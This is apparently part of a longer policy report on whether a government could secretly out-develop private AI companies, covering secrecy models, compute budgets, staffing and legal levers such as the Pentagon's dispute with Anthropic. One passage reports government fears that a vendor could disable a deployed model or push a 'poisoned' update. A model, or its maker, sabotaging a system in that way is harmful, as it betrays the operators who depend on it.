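With a half-life of 12 months, about 5.8% of the remaining secrets get out each month (ln 2 divided by 12). If the agency adds 0.2 units a month, its stock of secrets grows until the monthly loss is also 0.2 units. That happens at about 3.5 units, or *a* · *h* / ln 2. The outsiders' hidden stock settles in the same way at (1 − *p*) · *h* / ln 2. The agency also lags behind by the published results it has not yet absorbed, which amount to *p* · *d*. Its lead, in months of outside progress, is therefore:

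lead = (*a* − (1 − *p*)) · *h* / ln 2 − *p* · *d*

An agency that does a fifth as much research as outsiders, and takes two months to absorb what they publish, leads by about 1.5 months if they publish everything. It falls about 3.1 months behind if they publish 70%, and the two are level if they publish about 90%.

The formula compares the agency with all outsiders combined, as if they shared their secrets with each other. Companies keep secrets from each other, so a single company knows less than the whole group. The last column of the table assumes that three equal companies do all the outside research and learn from each other as slowly as the agency learns from them.

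| Share published | Lead over all outsiders combined | Lead over one of three equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1.5 months | +2.8 months |
| 90% | −0.1 months | +2.3 months |
| 70% | −3.1 months | +1.3 months |
| 30% | −9.3 months | −0.8 months |

An agency could therefore have the best model in the country without knowing everything its competitors collectively know. On these numbers, it would keep its lead over each company as long as the companies published at least about 45% of their results.

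Better secrecy does not always help the agency, because the companies also benefit from it. If secrets had a half-life of five years, the agency would lead all outsiders by about 15 months when they published all their research, but would be 10 months behind when they published 70% of it.

Privileged access to the companies' unpublished work considerably improves the agency's position. Suppose outsiders publish 70% of their work and the agency's own secrets keep their 12-month half-life, but inspections and private briefings reduce the half-life of the companies' secrets to three months. The agency then goes from 3.1 months behind to about 0.8 months ahead. Without that access, it would have to nearly double its own research to catch up.

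In the model, progress is a steady flow of equally useful results, but real research includes occasional breakthroughs that matter more than years of small improvements. The model also measures only knowledge, and an agency that knows how to build the best AI system may not have the chips to train it.

### Bostrom on openness

An agency may also be unable to use a paper it has read. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) points out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first keeps a brief monopoly even after publishing it. Companies do some original research partly to build the skill needed to understand other people's. If an agency only read papers and did no research of its own, its delay, *d*, would probably keep growing.

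A secret agency also has trouble hiring the people who could shorten that delay. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and Bostrom thought this mattered most to the best young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. An agency that forbids them to publish has to attract them in other ways, such as with higher pay, better computers or an appeal to duty.

Openness also improves a small group's chances of finishing first. If everyone works in secret, each developer must make all the necessary discoveries itself, so a group twice the size of another has more than twice the chance of winning. This favours large corporations and national projects. A group's chances are roughly proportional to its size when everyone publishes, because the winner may be whoever adds one last insight to a shared body of ideas, and a small group can realistically hope to win.

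An agency that reads public research but publishes none of its own can build on other people's ideas, and if it finds the last insight needed for advanced AI, nobody else learns of it. But any company can do the same, and once several do, the agency has much less public research to draw on.

When everyone has the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data matter more. Bostrom noted that governments can control computing power to some extent, while an algorithmic breakthrough might come from any small group. Open research could therefore help a state with a lot of computing power. It also keeps more competitors close to the frontier, which makes it harder for anyone to monopolise AI. A leader with rivals close behind may be unable to pause for, say, six months of safety work without losing its lead.

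A state that wanted a monopoly would want others to publish as much as possible while it was behind. Once it was ahead, their papers would mostly help rivals catch up, so it would have more reason to suppress research, for example with secrecy orders like those two inventors of encryption devices received in 1978.

### How much the leading companies still publish

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In early 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that the top companies were telling staff to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. In June 2026, The Information described frontier companies as still cutting back on the research they published.

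John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford, and colleagues measured how much research was published by all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted papers and preprints only if a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, which suggests that the company did much of the work. More than half of the companies had published none, and all 317 together accounted for about 0.1% of AI papers in 2025. The Chinese newspaper article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

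This does not mean that 99.9% of progress is now hidden. Most AI papers contribute little to the frontier, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40% of the citations to the papers in the study. The sample also leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google, as well as the blog posts and technical reports in which AI companies often describe their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that the form of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them.

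The leading companies have also become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) found that the industry was withholding key information. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish about their models because they worry about trade secrets (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

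The companies also have little commercial reason to publish. Google's paper on the transformer is the usual cautionary example. Nobody paid Google for the parts it had patented, according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta.

Some hidden work may also stay hidden longer. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. If the companies withhold such models, outsiders will learn little about how the models work.

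Chinese research is an important exception. China leads the world in AI papers and citations, and its share of the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The blog Roughly Daily contrasted the secretive start-ups with the Chinese company Moonshot, which released its Kimi K3 model openly. An American agency could therefore learn a lot from Chinese publications, while a Chinese agency could learn less and less from American ones.

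Nobody knows what share of frontier progress the companies publish, but it is probably well below the 90% at which the agency in the example breaks even against all outsiders. If so, an agency that relied only on public research could follow the leading companies but not overtake them.

### Results that companies share with the agency

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the NSA learned of them privately. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

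The arrangement resembles one from the 1970s, when IBM also kept a discovery quiet after talking to the NSA. But IBM stayed silent for 20 years, while the AI companies told the public within months that the weaknesses existed.

A few months earlier, Anthropic had been more open. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Claude had helped find attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Because the later discoveries did concern cryptography in current use, the companies had a good reason to withhold the methods, whatever the NSA wanted.

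Private briefings like these can put an agency ahead of the public and foreign governments, though not ahead of the companies that brief it, even if the agency discovers nothing itself. The lead may be short, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other. The companies warned in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs."

### Working without outside critics

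Ellis showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but nobody at GCHQ found a practical method for more than three years. Then the agency hired Cocks, a young number theorist. In Singh's account, a colleague described the problem to Cocks, and he solved it in about half an hour. Many mathematicians outside the agency had the same training, but secrecy prevented GCHQ from asking them.

Secrecy also made it difficult for GCHQ to know whether its methods were safe. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson acknowledged that his system was secure only if nobody found a good way to solve the mathematical problem facing an eavesdropper. The only convincing evidence that such a problem is hard is that many capable people have tried and failed to solve it. Researchers anywhere could try to break RSA because it was public, but GCHQ had only its own small staff to test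 its methods. This may explain why it hesitated to use what it had found.

Critics inside an agency can do some of the checking that outside researchers would do. According to Singh, Williamson set out to prove Cocks wrong and found a new method while trying. A secret laboratory can also check some of its own results more easily in AI. If a new training method produces a model that writes better software, the laboratory can see this by running the software.

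Other mistakes are harder to catch from inside. A team might overestimate a model because the test questions had leaked into its training data, or exaggerate its results to keep its funding. In 2015 Ioannidis publicly questioned the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that later turned out to have committed fraud. Outsiders could not challenge a secret government laboratory in this way, because they would not know which laboratory to question.

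In the illustrative model, if mistakes of this kind wasted a third of the agency's work, its lead over outsiders who published everything would shrink from about 1.5 months to 0.3.

Outsiders may also distrust a secret result that is sound. For years, many people suspected that IBM and the NSA had hidden a "trap door" in DES, because nobody would explain how they had chosen the S-boxes. The suspicion eased after public researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis and could see that the hidden design choices had made DES stronger, since its S-boxes resisted the attack far better than randomly chosen ones.

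In December 2026, the NSA called the AI companies' discoveries of encryption flaws "a significant threat" on the same day that a joint statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Independent cryptographers could not determine which was right, because neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms.

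## Whether a state could outspend and outbuild private AI companies

Published research and private briefings can bring an agency close to the leading companies, but to overtake them it would have to train better models, which takes money, chips, electricity and skilled people. The US government is far richer than any company, but private firms now spend so much on AI that matching them would be one of the largest projects in American history.

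### Money

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the equivalent today at $100 billion a year, and *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts it at $122 billion. The second paper also estimates that NASA cost 0.8% of output at the height of the Apollo programme, which would now be $244 billion.

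Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or 93% of the company's $115.8 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data-centre customers worldwide therefore spent about as much with Nvidia in three months as a new Manhattan Project would cost in a year.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026. In the third quarter they spent more than $2 billion a day. Some of this money went to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers only AI chips and data centres, and expected worldwide spending on them to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is about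 3% of US output, more than seven times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

The US government could afford to compete. It spends about $7 trillion a year and can borrow more cheaply than any company. The companies are stretching their finances. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. But AI developers' sales are growing fast. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). A secret programme could not sell its models to the public, so taxpayers would have to cover the whole cost.

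To have the best model, a state would need to beat only the leading developer, not the whole industry. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, about what Turchin thought the NSA's budget was for a whole year. If compute were available to rent, $122 billion a year would pay for more than twice as much as OpenAI planned to use in 2026.

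That advantage would not last long if the state's budget stayed the same. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. If those trends continued, both companies would be spending more than $122 billion a year before the end of 2027.

A budget that size would also be hard to hide. The US government publishes the total it spends on intelligence, which was just over $100 billion in fiscal 2024. A secret AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would roughly double that figure unless officials concealed the money in other budgets.

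### Chips and electricity

More money would not immediately produce more chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and the company cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because its suppliers were late delivering capacity. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. The US government could outbid other customers or use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first, but in the short run it would mostly take chips from American companies.

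Researchers compare the computing power of different chips by converting it into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

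In the illustrative model of a secret lead, the agency did a fifth as much research as all outsiders combined. If research effort is proportional to compute, such an agency would have needed about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as many as Anthropic had. It might have needed only about 600,000, because it would have had few customers to serve, and OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve customers. But at OpenAI's rate of power use, even 600,000 would have needed nearly 700 megawatts, not much less than the city of San Diego uses on average.

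An agency would also have to keep up with the rapid growth of private data centres. As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre was a site of about 1,037 megawatts in New Carlisle, Indiana, built by Amazon and used by Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Berg and Ho noted that xAI built its first Colossus site in just over four months, when 16 months would normally count as very fast. If the record kept doubling every seven months, a government site planned to match the current record and built in 16 months would open with about a fifth of the computing power of the largest site at that time.

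Unlike the US government, the Chinese government could power a very large project more easily than it could get enough chips for it. Chessen and Martell wrote that China was expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States and planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. But American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

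### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch in July 2025, calculated how large a training run the US government could carry out by the end of 2027 if it spent as much as it had on Apollo. They assumed strong political support and, crucially, that the government would pool private companies' compute in one project. They did not predict or recommend such a project, and they left open how secret it would be.

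They calculated this in two ways. In the first, they assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. With the chips running for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, this gave a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations. In the second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of 3 × 10^29 operations.

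Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations was possible. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 500 times the largest run known when Epoch made the estimate. Epoch had previously expected runs of this size around the end of the decade.

Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply. Their estimate looks too low. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, the project's 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 gigawatts. Even if chips became 40% more energy efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the project would need about 15 gigawatts.

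Private plans have since caught up with much of this imagined project.

| | National project by the end of 2027 | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $732 billion over three years | $720–740 billion in 2026 alone, at four companies |
| Compute | 27 million H100-equivalents | About 21 million at OpenAI by the end of 2027, if it meets its forecast |
| Power | 7.4 gigawatts, or more likely about 15 | About 12 gigawatts at OpenAI by the end of 2027 |
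| Largest training run | All 27 million H100-equivalents for 100 days | About 2.5 million H100-equivalents |

The OpenAI figures are rough because the company's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, for which Epoch AI used 12 as an example. The compute figure also assumes the same 40% yearly gain in efficiency. OpenAI would spread this capacity over many sites and use much of it to serve customers.

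No company is likely to put anywhere near that many chips into one training run by then. The figure of 2.5 million comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which assumes that training runs keep growing at their recent pace. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 740 runs in 100 days, or 7% of the national run. The faster, less precise arithmetic that Berg and Ho assumed would roughly double that share.

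The national project's main advantage would therefore be using everyone's chips for one model. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The government would get this compute by taking over the companies' machines rather than by outbuilding them.

They also said the project might fall short. A war over Taiwan could both prompt the government to start it and cut off Nvidia's supply of chips, and a sudden increase in demand would raise prices. Developers also have to test a new method at several smaller scales before using it in an enormous training run, and more money does little to speed up those tests. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required much more human effort than the company had expected.

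### The Genesis Mission

The US government's most prominent AI project, the Genesis Mission, is tiny compared with the investments of the largest technology companies. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for work related to the mission. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent that much on capital investment every five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

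About 15 federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official in charge, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should. In an interview with Zhang, he disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research.

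Most of the industry support came from 11 companies, which in October pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Nvidia's pledge was worth less than one day of its data-centre sales. The companies mostly pledged goods and services that they sell, so the pledges probably cost them less than the stated value.

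The Genesis Mission aims to speed up science, and nothing in its public record suggests a secret attempt to build a frontier model. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, laboratory equipment, AI systems and scientific data. Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reports that the government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The winning teams included more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profit groups. The department has also started an initiative on open models. A secret programme to overtake OpenAI would be unlikely to depend on OpenAI for its tools or invite about 70 outside organisations to join, as the mission does.

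Some of this work could still be useful to a secret programme. The department is preparing scientific data for AI, and national security is one of the mission's stated purposes. The secure government computing under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 is separate from this work. But Congress refused to provide $1.2 billion for a public, popular cause, which suggests that a president would struggle to get a hundred times as much without an emergency.

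### Finding the staff

A frontier AI developer needs far fewer people than the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project. OpenAI has roughly 4,500 employees, many of whom work on products and sales, so a state programme might need only several hundred experienced researchers and engineers. Recruiting them would be difficult because the companies already employ most of the people who have trained a frontier model.

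The government pays far less than the companies do. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 a year in 2025, when Meta was offering leading researchers very large pay packages, according to Epoch AI. The government has ways around its pay scale, such as special hiring rules and the private contractors that run Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, though it limits how much of a contractor's salary it will reimburse. These limits are more of a legal and political problem than a financial one, because Congress could lift them. Paying 1,000 researchers $5 million each would cost $5 billion a year, only about 4% of a Manhattan Project-sized budget.

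Security clearances would be harder to deal with than pay. Only US citizens can normally hold one, and a full investigation can take many months. A large share of researchers at American AI companies come from abroad, many of them from China. Those who have become citizens can apply, but having close relatives in a rival country may delay or prevent approval. A secret programme that followed the usual rules would lose many of the best candidates regardless of pay.

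Governments can relax these rules in an emergency. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and several other leading scientists on the Manhattan Project were refugees from Europe. This flexibility also harmed security. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed designs for the bomb to the Soviet Union.

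Many researchers may not want to work in secret. A ban on publishing deters them less now that AI companies publish so little themselves, but a government researcher would get no company shares and could not freely use classified knowledge in a later job. Some researchers object to military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let it expire. A war, or strong evidence that China was about to take the lead, could change many people's minds.

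### Whether AI could replace the missing researchers

If AI systems could do most of the research, a secret agency might need only a few dozen people to direct them. It could choose these people from staff who already had clearance, which would largely solve the problems of pay and citizenship. This is the best reason to think a state could build a frontier programme without hiring hundreds of people from the companies.

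AI takes part in a growing amount of research. Coding agents are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that use of these agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate cannot continue for long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. Greater use also may not lead to equally more discoveries, because some of the extra work may lead nowhere.

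There is better evidence from cryptography, where Claude helped find attacks on HAWK and a weakened version of AES. An expert can check such an attack directly. Research on training methods takes longer to judge, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it can take weeks of expensive computing.

AI agents also remain less reliable than good employees at some ordinary research work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities. Running a research group differs from training a frontier model, and models may do better on problems where a computer can score the answer. But the result suggests a risk for an agency with few experts, which would have fewer people able to notice an agent's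 mistakes.

Models are improving quickly, so this weakness may not last. Even if it doesn't, automating research would probably help the companies more than the state. Automated researchers run on chips, and the leading companies have many more chips than any government agency is known to have. The companies also use their newest models before anyone else, so an agency that bought the released versions would be doing its research with older models than the companies use.

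An agency would benefit most from automated research if it had the companies' unreleased models and a large share of their compute. It would then need very few specialists of its own, but it would probably need legal power over the companies to get the models and compute.

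## How a government could take control of the companies

A state that cannot outbuild the leading AI companies could try to control them instead. American officials have several ways to do this, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Power | Legal basis | What it can force on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Freedom to choose suppliers | Nothing, unless the company wants the contract |
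| Defense Production Act | Statute of 1950 | Filling government orders before others |
| Exclusion from contracts | Two laws on supply-chain security | Loss of defence business |
| Equity stake | Spending laws or a negotiated deal | Only what a shareholder can demand |
| Seizure with compensation | A statute that permits it | Surrender of property, but not of staff |
| Nationalisation | A new act of Congress | Surrender of the business, and possibly a ban on rivals |

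### Purchasing terms

Like any large customer, an agency can refuse to buy a model unless the company accepts its conditions, such as letting the agency run the model on its own computers. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

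A company can turn such terms down, and the leading ones can afford to. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is up to $100 million a year, about a thousandth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised sales in August 2026.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The Act lets the government collect information about industry, and the Biden administration used this power as the legal basis for its reporting rules on large training runs. Boak (2024) reported the start of the scheme in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

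The act also lets the president require a company to fill an order for national defence before its other orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The government pays for what it orders, and the owners keep the company. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale.

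Suppose the Pentagon used the act to order an AI model without limits on its use. The developer could argue that the limits were part of its regular terms, and the Pentagon could answer that the developer had already relaxed them for some customers. The developer would have a better argument if it had trained the model itself to refuse certain tasks, because a model without those refusals would be a product it did not supply. No court has decided how the act applies to such a case.

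Finally, the president can allocate materials, services and facilities. To control the general distribution of a material, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting the defence need any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market. AI chips might well qualify, since even Microsoft could not get all the capacity it wanted in 2026. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario, the government uses this power to take up the compute that private developers need. A court might object if the government had no use for the chips and only wanted to deny them to others.

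In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have kept widening the meaning of "national defense", until the act became a general tool for intervening in the economy. If so, the act's text may restrain a president less than it appears to.

### Exclusion from contracts

Two laws let the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems as a "supply chain risk". The older one, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. Before using this law, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.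 The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

Neither law can compel a company to act, but a company that fears exclusion may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Hegseth used the threat of exclusion this way in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

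In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto.

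At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

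Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This threatened Anthropic much more than losing one contract would, because many of its other customers also work for the Pentagon. The company told the court that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this.

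Officials kept negotiating anyway. On 2 March Emil Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the designation, describing Anthropic as a "hostile" party. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April other agencies were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

### The two court rulings

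Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used both supply-chain laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for criticising them. She also found that they had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott it.

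Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see how it is used, change it or shut it down. The government therefore dropped its main claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

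A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. On 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority answered the free-speech claim by saying that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, according to the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

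The court had already deferred to the Pentagon in April, when it declined to suspend the exclusion because it did not want to manage how the military obtained vital AI technology during a war. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

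Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

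On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

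For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling prevents the wider boycott, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal. If the September ruling stands, officials can exclude a company for refusing their terms without proving that it meant harm. But exclusion deprives the government of the model it wanted, so it is more useful as a threat than as a way to obtain AI.

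### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). In it, he told military and intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can block the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that the government's forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

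It is less clear whether a company may still prohibit certain uses in its contract. Such a clause does not physically stop anyone, and according to Lin's findings, Anthropic already had no means of disabling Claude on Pentagon systems. However, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz read the memorandum's rule as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use.

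Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful. Nguyen wants Congress to decide. Nguyen also describes frontier AI as a technology that the government "cannot replicate", which is some further evidence that the government does not have a superior secret model.

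The ban on switching systems off could bring the government closer to holding copies of the models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can always cut off the service, so an agency that wants to rule this out needs a copy on government machines. The memorandum also calls for a plan to build high-security AI computing facilities, and lets agencies develop their own AI when commercial products are unsuitable. A secret programme would need both the facilities and the permission to develop AI. The memorandum does not order anyone to build a frontier model, though its classified annex may contain more.

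The threat to end contracts may be hard to carry out. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis from Fudan University, notes that the memorandum orders agencies to drop uncooperative suppliers but allows exceptions for those they cannot do without. The NSA was still using an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026, although Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked what the United States would gain by depriving itself of a leading AI company.

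### Equity stakes

A government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. No general law authorises such purchases, so officials have to find money that Congress has approved for a compatible purpose, and the company has to agree to sell new shares.

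The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives. In June 2025 the U.S. government obtained a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy it. The share gives the president a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company could give the president a veto over releasing a model or selling the business, at almost no cost. But the government could demand the U.S. Steel share only because it had the power to block a foreign purchase, and it has no such power when an AI company is not for sale to foreigners.

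### Seizure and the steel case

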